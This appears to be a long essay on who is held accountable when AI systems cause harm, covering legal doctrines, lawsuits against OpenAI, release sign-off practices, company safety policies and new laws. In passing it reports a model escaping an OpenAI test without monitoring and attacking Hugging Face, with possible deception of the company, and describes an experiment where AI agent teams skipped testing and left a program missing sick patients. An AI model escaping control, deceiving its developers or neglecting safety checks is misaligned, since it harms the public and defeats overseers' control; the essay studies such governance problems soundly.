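Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a largely automated system fails, people can end up blaming the nearest operator, who had limited control over it, instead of the system or its makers. The operator then shields the system from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from a crash. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

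Vasquez is only partly an example of this. Her job was to watch the road, and she could probably have prevented the death by doing it. But she was the only person prosecuted, although other people had removed the second operator and the emergency braking that might have made up for her lapse. The doctor who approved the gentamicin dose is in a similar position, though with a better excuse.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people divide blame for a crash. Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A primary driver controlled the car, a secondary driver could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. When only the secondary driver made a mistake, by overriding a correct decision, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine.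 When the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it, both were at fault, but if one was a person and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less.

The Tempe crash was this kind of case, since the software failed and Vasquez did not correct it. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might put too little pressure on the makers of such cars, and that national safety rules might work better. But their evidence comes from people reading short stories, while jurors hear days of testimony. The jury in *Benavides* gave the driver two-thirds of the responsibility but also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

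### Four ways to reach an individual

One response to the crumple zone is to hold more senior people accountable. Another reason to do so is that damages do little to deter a company that could never pay for a disaster, whereas its executives could lose their careers, savings and perhaps their liberty. Lawyers can already pursue individuals in several ways, and legal scholars have proposed another for engineers.

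| Route | Who answers, and to whom | For what | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager regime (UK) | A named executive of a financial firm, to a regulator | A breach of the rules in the executive's area | The breach, and that the executive did not take reasonable steps to prevent it |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine (US) | An executive with authority over the problem, to a criminal court | The company's violation of certain laws, such as those on food and medicines | The violation, and that the executive had the power to prevent or correct it and failed to |
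| Duty of oversight (Delaware) | Directors and officers, to their own company | Failing to watch for serious risks | Bad faith, such as making no attempt at oversight or knowingly ignoring warnings |
| Professional malpractice (proposed for AI engineers) | An individual engineer, to the victim | Careless professional work | That the engineer departed from accepted practice and this caused the harm |

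Only malpractice is designed to compensate the victim. The other routes can still change how executives behave before anybody gets hurt.

### Reasonable steps

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators had trouble penalising the people who had run failed banks, because each could say that someone else had made the decision. The senior managers and certification regime, which began with banks in 2016, requires every senior manager to have a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, a regulator can fine the manager or ban them from the industry. The regulator must prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager, but changed this before the rule took effect.

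An ordinary computer failure shows how the test works. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not made sure that TSB obtained enough assurance that its supplier was ready to run the platform, and the fine did not depend on whether he understood the supplier's code.

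There is no separate post for AI. Regulators asked firms whether to create one, and most replies were against it, according to *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026). Whoever is responsible for a business area is therefore also responsible for the AI used in it. The head of retail lending, for example, answers for the model that helps decide on loans, even if nobody has told her so. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects the executives in charge of operations and risk to share the responsibility, but doubts that she could avoid it by blaming them.

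What she has to do is less clear. On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, were not doing enough about the risks of AI. It called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers need about AI that could harm customers. The FCA does not appear to have issued this guidance by early December, and the committee cannot compel it to.

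The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives an example of a decision that the guidance would need to cover. A senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, despite imperfect safeguards and advisers' warnings that it will sometimes behave unpredictably. Customers now wait two days for a decision instead of a month. For 95% of them the decision is the same as before, but for the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but thinks the point is open to dispute. Much would depend on facts the example leaves out, such as whether the manager's firm could have identified the difficult 5% and sent them to a person, and how quickly the manager acted once complaints came in.

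The regime covers only financial firms, so it does not apply to executives at hospitals or AI developers. If it had, it would have made a difference at OpenAI in July 2026. The leaders who handled the security incident before the Hugging Face attack might escape a charge of recklessness if they did not know what their colleagues had seen. Under a reasonable steps test, a regulator could ask why nobody had made sure such a warning would reach them.

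### *United States v. Park*

American food and drug law is harsher, because an executive can be guilty of a crime without having intended it or taken part in it. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rats in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and wrote to him. When they returned in 1972, conditions were better, but there were still rats. Park said he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him, he was fined $250, and in 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The government had to prove only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so. An executive can argue in his defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

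Later sentences have been heavier. Eggs from the company Quality Egg caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. Its owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter, who helped run it, pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers, and a judge sentenced each to three months in prison. The government accepted it had no evidence that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

The doctrine applies only under certain statutes, mainly those on food, medicines, medical devices and pollution. None covers AI models in general, but some AI systems are medical devices. American law does not treat software that advises doctors as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The doctor in the gentamicin case could not, so if the hospital were American, the assistant would probably count as a device. Its opacity would then be part of the reason its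 maker's executives could be prosecuted under *Park*. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company broke the rules on devices, for instance by selling the assistant without the required clearance, and one wrong dose would not prove that.

Convicting someone who did not know about a violation looks unfair, which is one reason to reserve the doctrine for dangers that executives know come with the business. Park himself is a less sympathetic example, because the inspectors had written to him. A similar law for AI would be easier to defend if it punished executives for breaching specific duties, such as stopping a test after a model escapes, than if it made them criminals whenever a model did harm.

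### The duty of oversight

Delaware law governs many large American companies, including the OpenAI companies that Florida is suing. Since *In re Caremark* (1996), Delaware courts have expected directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious problems, and then to monitor it. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, a working paper for the European Corporate Governance Institute, describes how hard it is to win a claim that directors breached this duty. Directors are usually not liable unless they "utterly" failed to set up controls or "consciously" failed to monitor them. Corporate officers have a similar duty.

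Courts have become more willing to hear these claims when the risk is central to the business. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria killed three people. The company made little else, but its board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to go ahead. Petrin suggests this could make it easier to sue directors over AI that is central to a company's business or especially risky, though courts have not yet tested the idea.

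Lawsuits by victims can strengthen a later claim against the board. A jury recently found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms that harmed a young user. Petrin recounts that John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, then asked how the companies' boards would respond to the verdict. A director who had never heard of a danger may be careless, but knowing of it and doing nothing is much closer to bad faith. OpenAI's directors could hardly claim not to know about the Raines' lawsuit or the attack on Hugging Face.

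Damages in these suits normally go to the company, because the directors owe their duty to the company and its shareholders. The directors themselves may not pay much. In 2021 Boeing's directors settled a claim that they had neglected aircraft safety before two 737 MAX crashes, and their insurers paid the company $237.5 million.

### Malpractice for engineers

Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks the law focuses too much on AI systems and too little on the people who make them. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), he argues that negligence should be the starting point because it directs attention to human conduct. He describes two ways this could affect engineers.

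The first approach treats engineers as ordinary employees. The company would be vicariously liable for an engineer's carelessness, so it would insure itself and defend her. Plaintiffs would have little reason to pursue her personally because the company has more money. Choi warns that companies could avoid some of this liability by giving work such as cleaning data to independent contractors.

The second treats engineers as professionals, like doctors and lawyers, which changes what a plaintiff must prove. Following industry custom is not a complete defence to ordinary negligence, but in a malpractice case a court generally judges the defendant by what members of the profession actually do. Where they disagree, someone who follows the practice of a respectable minority is not negligent. Choi thinks this may suit AI because practices change quickly and experts have not agreed on the best ones.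 Engineers would have to testify about what is normal in their field, and a court could still condemn a practice that is obviously unacceptable.

His suggestion could make engineers harder to sue. If every leading developer gave its testers one week, a week might become the custom, and an engineer who followed it would be safe from liability. Under the ordinary standard, a jury could decide that all the developers should have tested for longer. The customary standard works better where a profession has strict habits and members willing to testify against one another, and AI engineering has had little time to develop either.

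Choi notes that the usual restriction on claims for purely financial loss does not apply to malpractice, which helps people who have lost only money. However, professionals mostly owe their duties to clients. The woman whose job application the screening software rejected was not a client, so malpractice law would probably not help her.

Each engineer would also need malpractice insurance, which did not exist for AI work when Choi was writing. Choi is not convinced by the common view that a profession needs licences too, but he says that licensing would keep out unqualified people, and that existing workers could receive licences automatically to avoid shrinking the workforce. An individual policy would be of little use after a catastrophe, and engineers have less control than their managers over when a model is released. Malpractice seems better suited to bad work by an identifiable person,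 such as falsifying a test result, than to a decision made by the whole company.

### The suits against Sam Altman

Some plaintiffs have sued chief executives. But company officers are generally liable only for wrongs they personally directed or took part in. The opinion site American Courant makes this point in calling Florida's case against OpenAI's chief executive a stretch.

The 1986 case *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* shows what taking part can mean. After a burglary, a woman put up extra lights outside her flat, and the board of her housing association ordered her to take them down. She cut the power to them, and an intruder attacked her that night. California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue the board members personally because she alleged that they knew of the danger and had made the decision themselves.

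Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. PPC Land (2026) lists ten counts, including negligence, defective design and fraudulent misrepresentation, and possible civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that Altman "personally directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment" of ChatGPT. This is broad enough to describe most of a chief executive's job. The Raines' allegation that he overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o is closer to the kind of personal decision in *Frances T.*

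The courts have so far decided only which court should hear Florida's case. OpenAI moved it to federal court in July, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September the case went back to state court. *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims, even though some depended on a breach of federal law.

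Later that month, Florida requested a temporary order that would bind Altman as well as OpenAI and stop them from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. As of early December, no judge appears to have ruled on whether Altman can be personally liable. Florida prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation after reading conversations that a gunman had with ChatGPT before a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to the state's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

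On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two members of her family and then six people at her former school. OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence the previous June but had not told the police. The province sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. It alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

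If the province can prove that Altman made this decision, he could not say that he was being blamed merely for his job title. The public evidence so far is indirect, since the complaint relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to hand over the killer's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A court could order the company to disclose the chats and its internal messages about them.

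The province must also show that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police about a user, and that a warning would probably have prevented the attack eight months later. It wants money for a replacement school and mental health care, but American courts often refuse to let governments recover the cost of public services from a wrongdoer. No court appears to have ruled on the suit yet.

### Scapegoats

Personal accountability could create a new crumple zone higher up. A company can dismiss one executive, announce that it has dealt with the problem and change nothing else. It can also assign responsibility to someone who lacks the power to act on it. Noon observes that many compliance and risk managers are becoming accountable for AI without having sought the role. If such a manager cannot delay a release, blaming her for the harm it causes is no fairer than blaming an operator for a crash when the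 brake had been disabled.

Individuals should be accountable for the decisions they had the authority to make. Under *Park*, an executive who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence. A British regulator has to consider what someone in the manager's position could reasonably have done. Under these tests, responsibility for the decisions about braking and staffing would fall on whoever made them rather than on Vasquez. The tests work best if, before anything went wrong, the company recorded who signed off on what.

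Authorities can penalise a person without letting the company off. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million and Abarca £81,620 for the same computer failure. Prosecutors in Arizona could have examined Uber's managers as closely as they examined Vasquez and still concluded that she had committed a crime.

### Over-caution

Managers may also refuse to use AI that would do more good than harm. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Treasury Committee apparently heard that unclear rules and fear of personal liability may be holding some firms back. In the law firm's example, an AI tool handles 10,000 customers, of whom 9,500 get the decision they would have got anyway four weeks sooner and 500 suffer serious harm. A manager who expects to be penalised for the 500 customers harmed but not rewarded for the 9,500 helped will be inclined to reject the tool, even if a fair judge of the whole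 result would approve it.

But managers are rewarded for faster and cheaper service, often with a bonus. Without personal accountability, the same manager might have gained from the 9,500 without losing anything over the 500. The reasonable steps test also concerns what the manager did, so a bad result alone does not make her liable. Much of the fear comes from not knowing what regulators expect, which is a good argument for the FCA's guidance but a weak one for removing the liability.

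Some extra caution might be welcome among developers racing to release a model. An executive whose own career is at risk has a reason to wait for the last test results even when the company would profit by ignoring them. But she may also become reluctant to put her doubts in writing, which would leave regulators with less evidence of what she knew.

### Executives who cannot understand the system

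Questioning an executive about a model that its own engineers can't explain may seem pointless. The Treasury Committee heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools. Addleshaw Goddard adds that thorough checks may be unrealistic when a supplier keeps its technology secret. Company law in Delaware and Canada lets directors rely in good faith on certain experts, but Petrin says this protection does not extend to AI tools.

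An executive can manage a model's risks without being able to explain it, though. The head of a hospital could ask how often the dosing assistant makes mistakes with kidney patients, who tested it, and what would stop a bad dose. If the supplier will not answer, the hospital can choose not to use the assistant for those patients. Executives make similar decisions about medicines and aircraft that they could not design.

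The Federal Court of Australia took a similar view of directors' own use of AI in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), a case about managers' duties that Petrin discusses. The court saw nothing wrong in principle with using AI to cope with long board papers. But it said that directors cannot excuse themselves by claiming they had too much to read, and that "ethical reasoning and judgment rests with directors, not machines". These remarks concerned AI summaries, but a director who approves a risky model because another program called it safe would also be leaving that judgment to a machine.

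A small bank may have no real chance of getting answers from a large AI company. This makes it less fair to blame the bank's manager alone and strengthens the case for questioning the supplier too. The Treasury Committee wants the UK's rules for critical suppliers to the financial system to cover the major AI and cloud providers. Those rules would let regulators supervise the supplier directly, but they do not make its executives personally accountable in the way the senior manager regime would.

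### Will personal fault matter less?

Petrin predicts that managers' personal fault will eventually play only a minor role. As AI systems do more of the work, a court may find no individual whose wrong it can attribute to the company. He therefore wants courts to ask whether the company as a whole used AI safely, rather than look for an individual's mistake.

This is nearly the opposite of Choi's worry that looking at systems lets the people who build them escape attention. The two views partly concern different kinds of harm. Searching for a guilty engineer is likely to produce a scapegoat when nobody made an identifiable mistake, as may be true of the gentamicin dose. But if someone overruled a warning, as British Columbia alleges, there is a particular decision to examine, and it was no less that person's decision because AI was used.

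Petrin does not expect managers' duties to disappear. He describes managers as stewards who make sure that the right systems, processes and controls are in place, and thinks their liability, if it survives at all, could depend on how well they do this. This stewardship is already most of what the reasonable steps test covers. Abarca was fined for failing to get assurance from a supplier, though he had not personally caused the computer failure.

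His forecast is more convincing about compensation than about deterrence. Victims need a defendant who can pay, and that will nearly always be the company. But a company may regard a fine as one more cost of releasing early, and its shareholders will bear most of it. An executive cannot pass a ban from the industry on to her employer, so she may take the threat seriously even if regulators seldom impose bans.

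## How can a company settle who is responsible before release?

British banks have to record which executive is responsible for each part of their business. The company that makes the hospital's dosing assistant has no such duty, but it could keep a similar record. The best time to write it is before a new version goes on sale, because after an accident the people involved have a reason to remember the decision differently.

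### Who signs, and what they sign

The company could start with a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Here the main claim might be that the assistant is safe for adult wards. That depends on smaller claims: the assistant makes fewer dangerous mistakes than doctors, including with kidney patients; hospitals will keep an automatic kidney check switched on; and the company will notice if the error rate rises. If nobody had tested the assistant on kidney patients, a reader could see that the claim about them had no support, whereas the missing test could go unnoticed in a folder of good results.

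People can also write a safety case to justify what they already believe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, but it missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. A company can reduce this risk by paying someone to argue that the product is unsafe.

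One named person should then read the safety case and sign the decision to release. This deals with the problem of many hands, since nobody can later say that the decision was somebody else's. The signed statement should cover one version of the product and list its known faults. For example, the signer might write, "I approve this version although it gives dangerous doses to 1 in 100 kidney patients, because hospitals must use the kidney check." A court or regulator can question that statement. The signature means little if the signer approves thirty releases a week or has no power to refuse one.

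The person responsible for the release may want it to go ahead, perhaps because her bonus depends on it. A separate team that did not build the product should therefore check the evidence and have the power to delay the launch. If the chief executive overrules the team, he should do so in writing. The team's power is only nominal if it reports to the head of sales or receives the finished product three days before the launch.

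Internal auditors later check whether the company did what it said it would. If they check more than the signatures, they might find that the tests covered an earlier version, or that half the hospitals had switched off the kidney check.

The company also needs a committee of directors who can hear from the safety team in private and stop a release, because the measures above don't restrain a chief executive who is in a hurry and can overrule everyone else. The committee needs to know about the decision before the release, because if it objects afterwards, the product will already be in use on hospital wards.

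Finally, an engineer who thinks the assistant is unsafe needs a way to reach someone outside her chain of command. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the leaders who handled the July security incident had not heard what OpenAI's staff had noticed. A channel for dissent can fail in the same way if reports go to the manager they criticise, or if nobody has to answer them before the release.

### Borrowing records from aircraft, hospitals and reactors

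*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI companies borrow from industries that already keep detailed safety records, so they would not have to invent all these documents.

Under DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, companies must connect each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. For the most critical software, someone other than the programmer must do some of the checking. Only part of this standard carries over to AI. The dosing company could connect the requirement "reduce the dose when the kidneys fail" to a test, but not to a line of code, because there isn't one. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge other differences: an AI model may gain abilities that nobody planned, and it can be dangerous while its developer is still building it.

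They borrow from healthcare the idea of telling hospitals how well a system works for different groups of patients. This would have warned the hospital about patients with kidney disease. They don't think it is enough by itself, because earlier decisions about data and training may cause a failure, so they want developers to document those decisions too.

Nuclear power provides a model for recording which risks a company accepted and why, but it also shows that formal procedures can fail. Research cited by Kierans and colleagues found that Japan's nuclear industry had such procedures before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, yet people still practised "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". More documents would not have prevented that. Auditors can better judge a company's records by whether they have ever changed a decision. If twenty safety cases in a row have not delayed a release,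 the auditors should check whether anyone reads them.

Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards already have legal force in the United States. In a 1932 case, a court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lost cargo because the boats had no working radios, although few tugs had them. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, suggests planning how to halt an AI system that poses unacceptable risks. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a developer without such a plan is probably already breaching its duty of care. That goes too far, because official guidance is only evidence of what reasonable care requires. A victim would still have to show that the missing plan made a difference.

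### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

Both companies publish policies on who approves the most dangerous models:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Internal experts | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "OpenAI Leadership" |
| What the board does | Receives the decision, and has to approve it in some cases | A committee of directors oversees decisions |
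| Who checks from outside | A yearly reviewer of procedure, and sometimes an expert on the risks | Four research organisations, since November 2026 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, comes closer to naming the decision-maker. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The policy does not name the officer, although Anthropic said in 2024 that a co-founder, Jared Kaplan, held the post.

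The officer interprets the policy, approves decisions under it and can receive complaints that the company has broken it, which creates a conflict of interest. To address this, Anthropic lets staff report anonymously, report to an executive who does not answer to the officer, or take a complaint about the officer to a director. The company also promises not to retaliate, and the board gets a summary of the complaints every quarter.

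Anthropic's directors usually learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. But the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that helps choose the board, must both approve the decision in advance if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. This is a sensible check, because any developer can make that argument. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust also gained the power in April to request an outside review of a risk report.

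Otherwise such a review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, calls the first condition a very high bar. The yearly outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

Anthropic has published some results of checking itself. In 2024 it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other tests. It judged the risk minimal and extended the deadline from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Its reason for the extension is plausible, and few companies volunteer such details, but the same company found the breach, judged how serious it was and then relaxed the rule.

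OpenAI's documents make it harder to tell who decides. Under the company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject. The 2023 version defined leadership as the chief executive or someone he designates, so an outsider could not tell who had approved a particular model. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay one. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is at least a named person with the power to stop a launch.

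OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, assigns responsibility to companies instead of people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. The framework requires something like a safety case, a written justification for accepting a model's risks that includes the conditions that might invalidate it. It does not specify, by name or post, who must sign this justification.

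Companies sometimes name the people responsible for a risk only during a dispute. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said that the leaders responsible for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work.

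Signing off releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during a test. OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A safety case for the test would have forced someone to explain why the model could safely run without that monitoring. OpenAI has since made the monitoring compulsory when training its most capable models, which requires about 20% more computing. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

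In November OpenAI also brought in four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessors may see problems that a reader of published reports would miss, but the right to assess a model does not by itself give them the power to delay its release.

### What the law adds

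OpenAI says that leading developers "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". California and New York have begun to change this. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws place their main duties on companies that train the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 deals with some of the same problems but is voluntary.

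| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Not among its four steps |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Not among its four steps |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who work on the most serious risks | None of its own, so general employment law applies | Not among its four steps |
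| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yes |
| Board committee | Not required | Not required | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it governs itself, but not to name the person who approves a release. Its most useful feature is that the developer must follow its own framework, so California's attorney general can enforce promises the developer chose to make.

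This gives companies a reason to promise less. In its framework for California, OpenAI says it "may" consult outside experts, which is a hard promise to break. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their legal frameworks separate from the more ambitious policies described above. That may make those policies harder for California to enforce, although the state could still sue a company for misleading the public about them.

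The protection for whistleblowers is more specific. If staff who assess or manage the most serious risks report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law, the developer may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Contractors and engineers in other departments may have to rely on weaker general laws.

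The definitions leave gaps. California's list of incidents covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so it might count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The laws also do little for the patient who lost his hearing, because they deal with catastrophes, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and the dosing company is far too small for their main duties to apply.

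The penalties are small for a company that hopes to raise more than $50 billion by selling shares. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. Neither law gives an official the job of approving a release.

### The White House accord

The accord is more ambitious about how companies should organise themselves. Its signers included President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* describes a one-page document under which companies should monitor their models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring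 works. An outside auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of directors should receive the reports.

These steps would address several of the failures described above, but the accord includes neither a named person to sign each release nor a channel for dissent. The auditor's report goes to the company's directors, who don't have to act on it. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", but rivals can't inspect one another's models without an agreement. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that the accord's scope and enforcement were still unclear when he announced it.

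The text does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Combining the two approaches would be better than using either alone, since the accord has the stronger list of controls and California has the power to punish a company that ignores them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told senators the day after the signing that evaluations inside companies should be compulsory, according to Roll Call. His organisation carries out such evaluations, so he has an interest in the outcome, but it is harder for a company to turn away an assessor that the law requires.

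### Does naming someone change what happens?

The newest evidence comes from an experiment on AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which target to prioritize.

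In some runs, one agent did the whole job, and in others, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. With the most capable model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two less capable models, the gap was five points or less. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix it when they found that it missed sick patients.

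The researchers then reorganised the teams. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, usually helped. Across the five models tested, a lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to about 32 points.

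Differences in testing, in finding harm and in trying to repair it statistically accounted for about three-quarters of the lead's effect. They explained almost none of the effect of the document alone, which seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious in general. In a second task, recommending news articles, the lead and document together again worked best, but this explanation was less well supported.

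Srinivasan and colleagues measured safety by how many sick patients the program caught, so a team that spent more money on treatment looked better, though a hospital with a fixed budget might not judge it that way. More importantly, the experiment used AI agents, which don't fear for their jobs or resent colleagues who delay their work. The results suggest what a company of people could try, but can't show that it would work there.

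Surgical teams using the World Health Organization's checklist confirm specific items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. The organisation recommends putting one person in charge of the checklist, with the power to stop the team from continuing until it has dealt with each item.

Arvid Haugen and colleagues tested the checklist in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015). They introduced it to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, one specialty at a time in random order, and compared about 2,200 operations without it with about 2,260 operations with it. The share of operations with complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but the drop was small enough that it could have been chance. The trial tested the whole checklist, so it can't show how much of the benefit came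 from giving someone the job of running it.

The same checklist had much less effect in Ontario, where the province made hospitals report publicly whether they were using it. David Urbach and colleagues examined 101 hospitals in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). Almost all reported nearly perfect compliance, but the complication rate only fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Researchers still disagree about why, but some teams may have completed the form without having the conversation it was meant to start. An auditor at an AI company would therefore learn more by sitting in on a few release decisions than by checking that every form was signed.
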